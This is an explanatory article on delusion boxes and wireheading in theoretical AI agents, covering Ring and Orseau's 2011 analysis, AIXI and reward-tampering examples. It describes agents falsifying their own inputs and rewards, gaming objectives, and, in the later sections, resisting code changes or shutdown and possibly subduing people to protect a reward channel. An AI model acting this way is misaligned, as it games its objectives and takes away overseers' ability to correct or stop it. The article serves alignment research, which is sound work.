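# Delusion boxes: why an agent that values its own inputs may stop looking at the world

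## Agents, inputs and goals: the setting before 2011

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, from a chess program to a robot. A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau introduced the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) to study a weakness in a common way of giving goals to artificial agents. If a program measures its success by its sensor readings, it can score well by falsifying them.

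Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a chess-playing agent that receives a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately capable agent can raise its reward only by playing better chess, as its designer intended. A much more capable agent may work out that the reward reaches it through a sensor, and that it could alter the sensor to report a win every time. Everitt and Hutter describe the tampering with a function, d. A judge looks at the board and emits a reward j, and the agent receives r = d(j). Before the tampering, d(j) = j. Afterwards, d returns 1 for every input, so the agent's reward no longer depends on the board. The designer wanted the agent to win games, but the agent maximises the number it receives from the sensor.

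### Actions, observations and value

In each cycle of the standard model, an agent outputs an action and its environment responds with an observation. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, splits this response into an ordinary part, such as a camera image, and a number called the reward. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that maximise such rewards. Hutter singled out the reward because people will eventually be part of the environment and will need a way to dictate what is good and what is bad. Formally, though, the reward is a piece of the input like any other.

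The record of all actions and observations up to some moment is the history, h. A utility function u assigns a number to each possible history, between 0 and 1 in Ring and Orseau's version, and the agent acts to make that number as high as it can over time. For a reinforcement-learning agent, u(h) is just the latest reward. The agent also needs beliefs, which Ring and Orseau write as ρ(o | ha): the probability of observation o after history h and action a. Utility and beliefs together fix the value v of every history and every action:

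v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here ha is the history h followed by the action a, and hao adds the next observation. The upper line defines the value of a history as the utility at that point plus the value of the best next action. The lower line defines the value of an action as the probability-weighted average value of the histories it might lead to. The two lines are applied in turn until the planning period ends. The weight w sets how much each future step counts. If w is 1 for the next m steps and 0 after that, the agent maximises its total utility over those m steps.

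In a simple example, a chess agent plays a match of two short games and has a sensor that reads 1 after a win and 0 otherwise. Before each game, the agent can either play, with a 0.6 probability of winning, or forfeit, which gives a reading of 0, and spend the time rewiring the sensor. The rewiring works with probability 0.9, and the agent can see whether it has worked. A rewired sensor reads 1 from the next game on, whatever happens on the board. The agent's utility is the sensor reading, and every game counts equally.

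The calculation works backwards from the last game. With an intact sensor, playing the last game is worth 0.6, and rewiring is worth 0 because no later game remains to benefit from it. With a rewired sensor, the last game is worth 1. In the first game, playing gives a reading of 1 with probability 0.6 and of 0 with probability 0.4, and either way the last game adds 0.6, so its value is 0.6 × (1 + 0.6) + 0.4 × (0 + 0.6) = 1.2. Rewiring gives 0 in the first game, then 1 in the last if it worked (probability 0.9) and 0.6 if it did not, so its value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The agent therefore plays chess in the first game, since 1.2 is greater than 0.96.

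With a third game, rewiring first becomes the better choice. It is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.92, while playing first is worth 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. The utility function is the same in both matches, but the longer match leaves more games to make up for the one lost to rewiring. A designer who tested this agent only in two-game matches would always see it play honest chess.

### AIXI, an agent nobody can build

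Unlike the chess agent, an agent in an unfamiliar world does not know the odds, so it needs some initial estimate of which worlds are likely. Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI, first proposed in 2000, treats every computer program that could generate its observations as a hypothesis about the environment, and it favours short programs. A program q of length |q| bits gets the weight 2^(−|q|), so a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million. This is a form of Occam's razor, since a short program can only express a simple regularity.

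When an observation arrives, AIXI discards every program that would have output something else in response to the same actions. The weight of a history is what remains:

ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|), summed over all programs q consistent with h

AIXI calculates the probability of the next observation by dividing the total weight of the surviving programs that predict it by the total weight of all surviving programs. It uses these probabilities in the recursion above, with reward as utility, and evaluates every sequence of actions and observations up to its horizon. Ring and Orseau call agents built this way universal agents, and they vary only the utility function.

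No algorithm computes AIXI's choices exactly. Hutter describes a cut-down version that considers only programs up to l bits long and allows each one t steps per cycle. Its running time still grows as t · 2^l, and 2^l alone exceeds 10^30 when l is 100.

Such an agent is still useful for finding incentives, meaning actions that an objective makes worth taking. When an ordinary program leaves its sensor alone, tampering may not serve its objective, or the program may never have discovered it. AIXI overlooks no plan that it believes would serve its objective, so its choices show which actions the objective rewards. Ring and Orseau justify using incomputable agents in much the same way, because only these agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and the guarantee helps in discussing the theoretical limits of computable ones. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*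 (2020) makes a related point about safety research, that "future AI" is an informal notion and that analysis is hand-waving until a well-defined algorithm replaces it. A real machine may still not act on an incentive found this way, because it may lack the skill or, like the chess agent in its two-game match, the time.

Hutter's model also keeps the agent and the environment strictly separate. Each is a machine whose working memory the other cannot access, and only actions, observations and rewards pass between them. AIXI's planning therefore never has to allow for the environment damaging or altering AIXI. Ring and Orseau objected that nothing in the real world is separate from its surroundings in this way.

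### Utility from inputs and utility from the world

An observation-based utility function depends only on the agent's inputs, including the reward reading. A utility function can instead depend on the true state, meaning the state of the world apart from the agent's altered inputs. In the chess match, the two functions give different results as soon as rewiring becomes worthwhile.

| Match, and what utility counts | Play first | Rewire first |
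|---|---|---|
| Two games, sensor readings | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| Three games, sensor readings | 1.8 | 1.92 |
| Three games, games actually won | 1.8 | 1.2 |

An agent that counts games actually won loses a game by rewiring and gains nothing, however long the match. Everitt and Hutter compare the two designs to people who would and would not enter Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which supplies pleasant delusions.

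Designers nearly always want utility to depend on the true state, but a function of observations is far easier to write. One reason, as Everitt and Hutter explain, is that many goals are vague. Nobody has a formula for making humans happy, though a person can reward an agent in proportion to how pleased they are. Another reason is that the agent evaluates its own utility function, so the function must take the agent's internal picture of the world as input. If that picture is spread over a neural network whose numbers the designers cannot interpret, they cannot identify the part that represents, for example, a chessboard.

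This difficulty is acute for AIXI, because it models the world as a weighted mixture of programs that may have nothing in common except the observations they output. One program may represent squares and pieces, while another produces the same observations without containing anything like a board. A designer can replace the reward with any other function of the observations, and AIXI will maximise that instead, but the new function still depends only on inputs.

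### From rats to reward channels

Experimenters had produced an animal version of the problem half a century before. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported on rats that could send current into their own brains. In the setup described by Olds (1958) in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, a rat that stepped on a pedal received a shock of at most half a second through an implanted electrode. With the current off, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. With the electrode in a rewarding spot, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more, and in some spots it reached 7,000. One animal pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the next pedal, and they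 tolerated far more painful shocks to the feet than rats running for food after 24 hours without it. However, animals with electrodes in the telencephalon, farther forward in the brain, slowed down considerably when they had the pedal all day.

By pressing, the rats got a reward without the food or mates that normally come with it. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2013) calls the analogy precise for reinforcement-learning agents that use a delusion box. For agents without a reward signal, the analogy is less exact, and he treats the delusion box as a natural extrapolation. Even the reinforcement-learning case differs in one way, because the experimenters built the rats' shortcut and put it in the cage, whereas the chess agent would have to discover its own.

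The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's stories, starting with "Death by Ecstasy" (1969), a wirehead is a person addicted to a current in the brain's pleasure centre. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, applied the term to failures in the goal systems of AI, citing the real case of Eurisko. This program, by Douglas Lenat, invented its own rules of thumb and scored each for its worth. One rule's score rose almost to the maximum of 999. Lenat eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko was nothing like a universal agent, and it found this flaw in its scoring without foresight. The rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he eventually protected a small part of the code from the rest.

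Yudkowsky did not think wireheading was inevitable. He called it the "wirehead fallacy" to claim that any indicator of success must become the system's real goal. If a mind came to value its counter of achieved goals above the goals themselves, he asked, why would it not go further and prefer a mere belief that the counter was high? An AI that judges possible futures by its present goals would see a future with a runaway counter as a failure to meet them. Stephen Omohundro later made a similar argument that agents will protect their goals.

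That defence works for goals that refer to the world, but AIXI's goal refers to its reward channel. Yudkowsky (2005) reached the opposite conclusion about AIXI in *Technical definitions of FAI*, a mailing-list post. He argued that even if everything worked exactly as Hutter specified, AIXI would rearrange whatever part of the future it could affect to keep the channel at its maximum, with no regard for human lives. A self-improving version might instead redefine the channel as an internal counter, and a mathematical proof that it "maximises the reward channel" would still hold.

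Hutter had already considered the possibility and expected something milder. He wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten their human teachers for more reward, and that in the absence of such people AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". He thought it would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to improve its long-term survival, much as most people stay away from hard drugs. This argument holds only if tampering puts enough future reward at risk. Suppose that one rewiring attempt in five destroys the chess agent and the other four succeed. In a three-game match, rewiring first has an expected reward of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so playing is better at 1.8. In a five-game match, rewiring is better, with an expected reward of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 against 3.0 for playing. Playing would be better in matches of every length only if the chance of destruction were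 at least four in ten.

### Reward hacking, reward tampering and self-delusion

Reward hacking, the broadest name for these failures, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. It can happen without a falsified signal. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns that turning in circles is optimal. The robot's sensors are accurate and its reward calculation is intact, but its designers rewarded the wrong thing. Reward tampering is reward hacking that alters the reward calculation or the data fed into it. Examples are the rewired chess sensor and the Eurisko rule that added itself to the list of discoverers.

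Self-delusion means using a delusion box to raise utility without changing the true state in the intended way. It does not require a reward. For example, an agent whose utility counts correct predictions could feed itself a constant signal and predict it perfectly. If an agent has a reward reading and falsifies it, that act is both self-delusion and reward tampering.

"Wireheading" is less precisely defined. It usually means raising a reward signal by interfering with its source or channel instead of doing the task, as the chess agent does in Everitt and Hutter's example. Hibbard extends the term to agents that have no reward signal. It also covers an agent that threatens its teacher if the teacher, who gives the reward, counts as part of the source.

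## The delusion box and four kinds of agent (2011)

In Hutter's model, the agent cannot reach the channel that carries its observations. Ring and Orseau gave the agent access to that channel and kept the rest of the model, including the recursion that assigns values to histories and actions. They then compared four agents with different utility functions and concluded that three would falsify their own inputs, while the fourth, which seeks knowledge, would not. Orseau later acknowledged a different weakness in the knowledge-seeking agent.

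### A box between the agent and the world

Ring and Orseau divide the agent's surroundings into two parts. One is the true environment, which they call the "inner environment". For a chess agent, it contains the board, the opponent and everything else except the last stretch of the agent's input channel. The other part is the delusion box, and every observation passes through it before reaching the agent. Each cycle has three steps:

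1. The agent outputs an action a = ⟨d, aᵉ⟩. The first part, d, is a program for the box. The second part, aᵉ, is an ordinary action such as a chess move.
2. The true environment receives aᵉ and responds with an observation oᵉ.
3. The box runs d on this observation, and the agent receives the result, o = d(oᵉ).

The program d is a function from observations to observations, like the d in Everitt and Hutter's chess example. It initially leaves observations unchanged. The agent can replace it with a program that returns 1 for every input, or with one that changes only a single number in an observation. The agent chooses the program again in every cycle, so it can turn the falsification on and off. The chess agent that rewires its sensor has a crude version of this device, with only one program, which takes a whole game to install.

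Ring and Orseau intended the box to represent any shortcut of this kind in the real world, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. They thought an intelligent agent would probably find such a shortcut, because it would have a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings. For simplicity, they also assumed that the true environment cannot read d, so a supervisor there cannot look up which program the box is running.

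The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts. It has to infer this from how its observations respond to what it does. P is the probability the agent assigns to there being a delusion box.

### Four utility functions

All four agents plan the same way, using beliefs ρ. They differ in their utility function and horizon function, which sets the weight of each future step.

| Agent | Utility after history h | Weight of future steps |
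|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | 1 for each of the next m steps, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with every step |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | 1 for each of the next m steps, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | 1 for the step exactly m steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

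The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, and because the weights halve with each time step, reaching it sooner is worth more. The prediction-seeking agent always predicts the observation that ρ makes most probable.

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h), like AIXI's ξ(h), is the total weight of the programs that still fit the history. Utility therefore rises whenever an observation eliminates some of those programs. Suppose that four programs remain, each with a weight of 1/4. If an action leads all four to output the same observation, the agent learns nothing and its utility stays at −1. If the programs split two against two, either observation eliminates one pair and utility rises to −1/2. If all four outputs differ, only one program remains and utility rises to −1/4. These values lie outside the range from 0 to 1 that Ring and Orseau set for utility functions,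 but adding 1 to each would not change any of the agent's choices.

Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" and supported them with "arguments", rather than presenting theorems and proofs. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restated the results and agreed that the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ring and Orseau's general setting "hints at (but does not rigorously develop)" a wide class of utility functions.

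### The reinforcement-learning agent

The best program for an agent that maximises reward is a simple one, which replaces the reward reading with 1 and passes on the rest of the observation. The agent's only doubt is whether the box exists. Let r be the average reward per step that it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau compare the two options, and per step their comparison comes to this:

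value of using the box ≥ P × 1

value of leaving it alone ≤ P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The first line assumes the worst about a failed attempt: the agent receives 1 if the box exists and perhaps nothing if it does not. The second line assumes the best about honest work, which earns r if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not. The agent must prefer the box once the first quantity exceeds the second:

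P > P × r + 1 − P

P × (2 − r) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is about 0.53 when r is 0.1, 0.67 when r is 0.5, and 0.91 when r is 0.9. An agent that does badly at its task will therefore use the box on weaker evidence than one that does well.

The reason is easier to see if the condition is written as P × (1 − r) > 1 − P. The left side is the expected gain from using a box that exists. The right side is the maximum expected loss from trying to use one that doesn't. Suppose two agents both think a box is 60% likely to exist. The agent with r = 0.1 has an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and a maximum expected loss of 0.4, so it uses the box. The agent with r = 0.9 has an expected gain of only 0.06, which is less than 0.4, so the condition doesn't determine whether it uses the box.

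The formula gives the latest point at which the agent switches, but the agent may switch much earlier. If honest work earns r in every world and a failed attempt earns nothing, the condition becomes P > r. An agent with r = 0.1 then switches once it thinks a box is more than 10% likely. Even that threshold may be too high, because the agent sends a program and an ordinary action in the same cycle, so it can try the box while still playing chess.

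On the other hand, using the box takes no time or effort, while real tampering might. Suppose the agent must spend one step in five maintaining the box and gets no reward in that step. Using the box then yields an average reward of 0.8 per step, and the threshold becomes 1/(1.8 − r). For r = 0.5, it rises from 0.67 to about 0.77. For r = 0.8 or more, no probability is high enough, because honest work yields at least as much reward as the box.

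Hibbard points out that the argument does not depend on how the agent calculates its probabilities, so it is not specific to AIXI. Ring and Orseau add that it would also apply to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Requiring a proof does not stop the machine from using the box, because using the box does increase expected reward.

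Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that P is "as high as needed", but a reward-maximising agent may not explore that much. *AIXIjs* (2017), an account of a software demonstration of universal agents, cites a proof by Orseau that AIXI falls permanently short of the best possible behaviour in some environments. The agent eventually treats its current policy as good enough and further exploration as not worth the expected loss of reward. If its initial beliefs are biased enough, it may never try an alternative. Ring and Orseau's result therefore concerns what the agent does once it believes in the box, while whether it comes to believe in one depends on its initial beliefs and on what happens to it.

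### The goal-seeking agent

A delivery robot's goal might be defined as receiving three readings in a row: the right address, an open door and a signature. Delivering the parcel takes ten actions, but a delusion box can produce the readings in three steps. Because the weights halve with every step, the goal is worth 2^(−3) = 0.125 if the robot uses the box successfully and 2^(−10), or about 0.001, if it delivers the parcel.

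In general, let s be the length of the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal, and let n be the number of actions that the agent needs without the box. Each action brings one observation, so n is at least as large as s. Then:

value of using the box ≥ P × 2^(−s)

value of leaving it alone ≤ 2^(−n)

The agent uses the box whenever P > 2^(s − n), and may use it at lower values of P. For the robot, this threshold is 2^(3 − 10) = 1/128, or about 0.8%. If the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that a box exists, using the box is worth more than six times as much to it as delivering the parcel.

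The threshold depends only on the difference between the two lengths. If honest work takes one step longer than the box, the threshold is 50%, and each further step halves it. If the delivery took 20 actions, a probability of less than one in 100,000 would be enough for the agent to choose the box. A designer might most want a capable agent for long and difficult tasks, but on those tasks even a very small probability of a shortcut is enough to draw the agent away from the honest plan.

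Much of this effect comes from the steep horizon function. If each step of delay reduced the goal's value by 1% instead of half, the robot's threshold would be 0.99^7, or about 93%. This more patient robot would still use a box it was sure of, but would no longer use one on a mere suspicion.

The argument also depends on how the agent recognises its goal. A utility function can use the whole history, including the agent's actions, so a designer could refuse to count any history in which the agent reprogrammed the box. Ring and Orseau rule this out by defining their goal-seeking agent to recognise its goal from observations alone. This restriction is somewhat realistic, because a designer writing the exception would have to know which actions alter the agent's inputs, and a robot in the real world could alter them in many ways that nobody had listed.

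Once the robot has its three readings, it has no reason to go back and deliver the parcel. It can reach the goal only once, so every later action has a value of zero. Ring and Orseau's agents break such ties alphabetically.

### The prediction-seeking agent

A prediction-seeking agent would get a perfect score if the box gave it a constant signal. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will come to believe in the box before it learns to predict the world.

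They first limit the number of errors the agent can make. The agent predicts the observation with the most weight behind it. If a different observation arrives, it had at most half of the weight, so the error eliminates at least half. After k errors, at most 2^(−k) of the original weight remains. The program that describes the true world always survives, with its weight ρ(q), so k cannot exceed −log₂ ρ(q). If this program is 1,000 bits long and has a weight of 2^(−1000), the agent will make at most 1,000 errors, however long it runs.

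The true program is one of many that contain a delusion box, and their combined weight is greater than that of any one of them. Suppose their total weight is 2^(−20). By the same reasoning, about 20 errors should convince the agent that it has a box, long before it has found the true program. Once such programs have more than half of the remaining weight, the agent will set the box to output a predictable sequence. It then stops making errors and stops receiving the observations it could have used to learn how the world works.

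The limit holds for a single program because errors never eliminate the true program. A group of programs can lose members, so 20 errors is not a strict limit for the group. But the conclusion requires only that an agent can learn that it has a box before it can predict everything else, which is plausible for a simple box in a complicated world.

The box may also add very little to the agent's score. In a world that follows a fixed program of 1,000 bits, an agent without the box makes at least 999,000 correct predictions over a horizon of a million steps, so the box can add no more than 1,000. An agent that maximises its score will still use the box to gain them. In a noisy world, an agent without the box keeps making errors, so the advantage of the box grows with the horizon.

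An agent rewarded for predicting its future could make its predictions perfect even without a delusion box. Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that such an agent could jump into a trap where every observation is the same whatever it does. He mentioned this to distinguish learning to predict from seeking knowledge, since a knowledge-seeking agent would give no value to such a trap.

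### The knowledge-seeking agent

A knowledge-seeking agent gains most from observations it did not expect. It writes the box's program, so it knows in advance what a program such as "always output 0" will produce. Every hypothesis that includes a box predicts the same 0, so the observation eliminates none of them.

With the figures from the last example, the box alone can never reduce ρ(h) below 2^(−20), the combined weight of all the programs that contain a box. Observations from the true environment can reduce it further, towards 2^(−1000), the weight of the true program. An agent that minimises ρ(h) will therefore choose to look at the world. Orseau told Muehlhauser informally that an agent cannot add new knowledge to its environment, because it already knows whatever it would add, whereas rewards are easy to fake.

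Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". It has a reason to use the box occasionally, since trying it helps eliminate the programs that do not contain one. It could also use the box to swap the 0s and 1s in its observations. The agent can undo the swap, so it loses no knowledge and has no reason to stop under this argument. The argument rules out only the constant use of box programs that destroy information.

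The horizon function also allows the agent to put off learning. It gives weight only to the step m steps ahead, so an agent with only a few useful experiments left can postpone them without lowering its expected utility. At the next step it can postpone them again, and it could use the delusion box in the meantime. This matters less in a rich environment, where every step spent observing provides new information.

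Ring and Orseau's argument is about an agent that plans with perfect knowledge of what each action will reveal. Its utility still depends on ρ, so only what its observations have established counts towards that utility. Ring and Orseau expected the learning agent to behave similarly, by analogy with AIXI. The analogy is weak, because Orseau himself proved that AIXI can stay permanently below the best behaviour. Later work supports their expectation better. According to *AIXIjs*, Orseau proved that in deterministic environments, two closely related knowledge-seeking agents converge to behaviour that is optimal by their own utility functions.

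### Addicted to static

The restriction to deterministic environments is a serious limitation. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and watch television static for ever, and that "one could well consider this as 'self-delusion'".

*AIXIjs* traces the problem to the 2011 utility function, which does not distinguish between two reasons why an observation can be improbable. The agent may be unsure which hypothesis is true, or the hypotheses themselves may predict a random result. One related agent in *AIXIjs* receives a utility equal to minus the probability it had given to its latest observation. Suppose this agent can either do an experiment with two equally likely results or watch a screen that shows one of 1,000 equally likely patterns. The experiment has an expected utility of −1/2 and the screen −1/1000, so the agent watches the screen. It can do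 so indefinitely, because the next pattern is always just as improbable.

According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a knowledge-seeking agent may prefer the environment to the delusion box if the box's program cannot generate random observations and the agent cannot predict the environment. If the program had a source of randomness, the agent could fill its own inputs with random noise and score better than it would by studying the world. Ring and Orseau's result therefore depends on the box being unable to surprise the agent that programs it.

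Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired the agent by changing its utility to the reduction in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, measured as the entropy of its beliefs before an observation minus the entropy afterwards. An experiment that decides between two equally likely hypotheses is worth one bit. A pattern of static that is equally probable under both hypotheses changes no beliefs and is worth nothing, whether it comes from a television or a delusion box. Orseau and colleagues showed that this agent does not treat noise as information, avoids inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take.

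Things other than noise can also mislead the older design. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example with deterministic environments that may stop producing observations, so that the probabilities add up to less than 1. An agent that seeks improbable observations values an informative action at about 0.432 and an uninformative one at 0.5, so it chooses the uninformative one.

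### "Only in some inner value"

Ring and Orseau concluded from the four cases that every agent except the knowledge-seeking one is "not inherently interested in the environment, but only in some inner value". The inner value is the reward reading for the first agent, the satisfied goal condition for the second and the count of correct predictions for the third. When the inputs are accurate, an agent usually has to produce the intended result to get a high inner value, so the robot delivers parcels. The box lets the robot get a high value without delivering them, which still counts as success under its utility function.

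Others had noticed this feature of utility functions before. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) defines utility over sequences of perceptions and calls this perhaps its most philosophically questionable assumption. It compares the assumption to supposing that a person cares about their perception of their family and friends, and not about the people themselves. Ring and Orseau added an account of what a capable agent with such a utility function would do if it could control its perceptions.

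Their phrase does not quite distinguish the knowledge-seeking agent from the others, because all four agents have observation-based utility functions. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility, −ρ(h), is also a quantity inside the agent that it computes from its inputs. This agent differs because, at least without a source of noise, it cannot identify in advance an input that would satisfy it, as the other three can. Orseau suggested to Muehlhauser that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent cannot satisfy by faking, though he said he was not completely sure.

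For the other three agents, Ring and Orseau warned that it may take "a large amount of effort" to make the utility functions work as intended, especially in a world as complex as the real one. Their examples show why this could be hard. A designer might naturally try rewarding success, specifying a goal or scoring predictions, but each fails because the agent can produce the inputs that satisfy the function. A designer who keeps to such functions has to anticipate both which inputs would satisfy them and how an agent might produce those inputs.

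Ring and Orseau suggested that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objected that its utility and horizon functions are very specialised, whereas people will want agents for many other purposes. A company that needs parcels delivered, for example, has little use for a robot that only explores. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he added that a knowledge-seeking agent may still take harmful actions as a means to its goal, even though it avoids the delusion box. More sensors, more computing power and information that other people want to keep secret would all help it learn.

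## Which agents go blind, and what the risk of destruction changes (2011 onwards)

Three of Ring and Orseau's four agents use the delusion box, but not all of them stop observing the world. The reward-maximising agent has to overwrite only its reward reading and can go on observing everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the observations themselves, including any sign of danger. This difference matters in the second half of *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, where the environment can destroy the agent.

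### One robot, three designs

Suppose a delivery robot receives a camera image, a battery reading and a reward in each cycle. It has found a delusion box, and a lorry is reversing towards the robot.

A robot that maximises reward programs the box to replace the reward with 1 and pass on its other inputs unchanged. It sees the lorry, moves aside and later recharges, with its reward at the maximum throughout. Ring and Orseau compare this use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information. It loses only the true reward, and it can still observe that if the same information also reaches it another way, for example on a display in view of the camera.

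A goal-seeking robot whose goal is to see the right address, an open door and a signature has to feed itself those three images in place of the real ones, so it cannot see the lorry for three steps. A goal that took a thousand images to satisfy would blind it for a thousand steps. If the goal concerns only the images, the box can leave the battery reading unchanged, so how much the robot is blinded depends on what the goal mentions.

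A prediction-seeking robot might set every observation to a blank image and a full battery, and predict exactly that. It could safely let through any part of the real observation it could already predict with certainty, but that would tell it nothing new. It might fail to predict a warning of the lorry. The robot therefore cannot learn anything while its perfect score is guaranteed, and it stays blind for as long as it uses the box. Ring and Orseau thought the two self-blinding agents resembled human drug users more closely than the reward-maximising agent did.

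### An environment that can rewrite the agent

The standard model of agent and environment can represent a lorry crushing the robot's body. Orseau explained to Muehlhauser, using the example of a falling anvil, that the agent can predict it would then receive no more information or reward. However, the model assumes that the way the agent computes never changes, whereas a blow to the head, a drug or a hacker might change it.

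Ring and Orseau dropped this assumption. They placed the agent's code inside the true environment, where the environment can read and rewrite it, and supposed that an infinitely fast external computer runs whatever code is there. In each cycle, the agent outputs a program for the box, an ordinary action and the code it proposes to run next. The environment returns an observation and the code, c, that will actually run. They count the agent as dead when c no longer maximises its original utility function.

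The value of an action is now:

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [w · u(h′) + v(h′a′)]

Here h′ is the history after the new observation, and a′ is the action that code c chooses at that point. The earlier recursion assumed that the agent would take the best action at every later step, whereas this one uses the action chosen by whatever code the environment returns. A plan that leaves the agent running a poor program is therefore valued by the actions that program would choose.

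Ring and Orseau also introduced a fifth agent for comparison, the survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its own code unchanged. Its utility is 1 when c is its original code and 0 otherwise, and it weights each of the next m steps equally.

Such an agent has a reason to learn about its surroundings, since knowledge helps it avoid danger. Yet Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 5 that it will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, one action is always safe, while the other makes the environment delete the agent's code for one step and then restore it. Once the agent considers it probable enough that the environment works this way, it never takes the second action again. If that action later became harmless, the agent would not find out.

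For example, suppose the second action opens a door. The agent thinks that opening it will probably cause one step of deletion, but may instead reveal something that would prevent five steps of deletion later. If the bad outcome has a probability of 80%, opening the door has an expected gain of 0.2 × 5 = 1 and an expected loss of 0.8, so the agent opens it. At 90%, the gain is 0.5 and the loss is 0.9, so the agent leaves it shut. It then gets no more evidence about the door, so its estimate stays at 90% even if the door leads to something it needs to survive.

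The survival agent has little use for a delusion box, which gives it no information about threats to its code. Ring and Orseau mention one exception, an environment that rewrites any agent that does not use the box. The best survival strategy there would be to use it.

### The reward agent as a survival agent

In Statement 6, Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like a survival agent if three conditions hold. First, the agent already knows how its environment works. Second, the environment can replace the agent with only one other program, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action, makes the box output 0 and keeps itself in place. Third, the true reward also appears elsewhere in the observation, so overwriting the reward reading hides nothing.

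While its original code is running, the agent sets the box to give a reward of 1. Once the simpleton takes over, the reward falls to 0 and stays there. The survival agent measures utility the same way, as 1 while its code is intact and 0 afterwards. Both agents count the next m steps equally, so they rank all plans the same way. If m is 100, a plan that keeps the code intact for 40 of those steps is worth 40 to both agents.

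This result bears on whether a self-deluding machine would be harmless. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, reports the view that a system able to reward itself would do nothing useful, so nobody would have reason to pay for one. The survey also lists the possibility that such a system might subdue or even kill people to protect its reward channel. Statement 6 gives this worry some support. An agent that already gets the maximum reward can still lose its code, which its owners might change by repairing the agent or shutting it down. Because the reward-maximising agent is not blind, it could also detect such an attempt in advance. How far it would go to prevent one depends on how much interference it expected, which the argument does not settle.

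For learning agents, Ring and Orseau presented the equivalence only as a reasonable assumption. Even for a fully informed agent, the equivalence depends on the simpleton receiving a reward of 0, and the environment could give the simpleton a high reward instead.

### The Simpleton Gambit

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, a companion to the delusion-box paper, Orseau and Ring (2011) asked whether agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. In this version, the environment can read the agent's code but not change it. The test case is the Simpleton Gambit, in which an agent can obtain an extremely high payoff by turning itself into a program that can only repeat a default action. *Universal agents and utility functions* calls this a "Faustian deal".

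Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.5 per step for the next 100 steps, but would receive 1 per step as the simpleton. Accepting is worth 100 and refusing is worth 50, so a reward-maximising agent accepts. It loses nothing it values, because no choice of actions could earn more than 1 per step. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* points out, the agent does very badly if it is wrong about the offer, since it can no longer do anything else. If a false offer leads to no reward, this agent should accept only if it is more than 50% sure the offer is genuine.

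The survival agent refuses the gambit whatever it is offered, because the simpleton's code is not its own. According to Yampolskiy's summary of the companion paper, goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents do modify their code under pressure from the environment. To persuade a knowledge-seeking agent, the environment would have to offer information that the agent could not get by exploring. An agent that resists the delusion box could still accept this offer, because the information comes from the environment and the agent does not know it in advance. A reward-maximising agent with a working delusion box already receives a reward of 1 at every step, so it has nothing to gain from the gambit.

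### Living longer means being surprised

Using the box conflicts with staying alive if the agent has to blind itself to do so. Ring and Orseau expected a goal-seeking agent either to pursue its goal without the box or to find a safe state in which it could use the box for long enough. They suggested that it might make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The delivery robot would need to stay safe for only three steps to reach its goal.

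A prediction-seeking agent needs to stay safe for as long as it plans ahead. Ring and Orseau again considered only one possible replacement for it, this time a simpleton that lets the true observations through. In a complex world, those observations would cause many prediction errors, so the agent has a strong reason to keep its own code. To protect the code, it needs information about threats, but gathering that information leads to errors and may be dangerous. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma".

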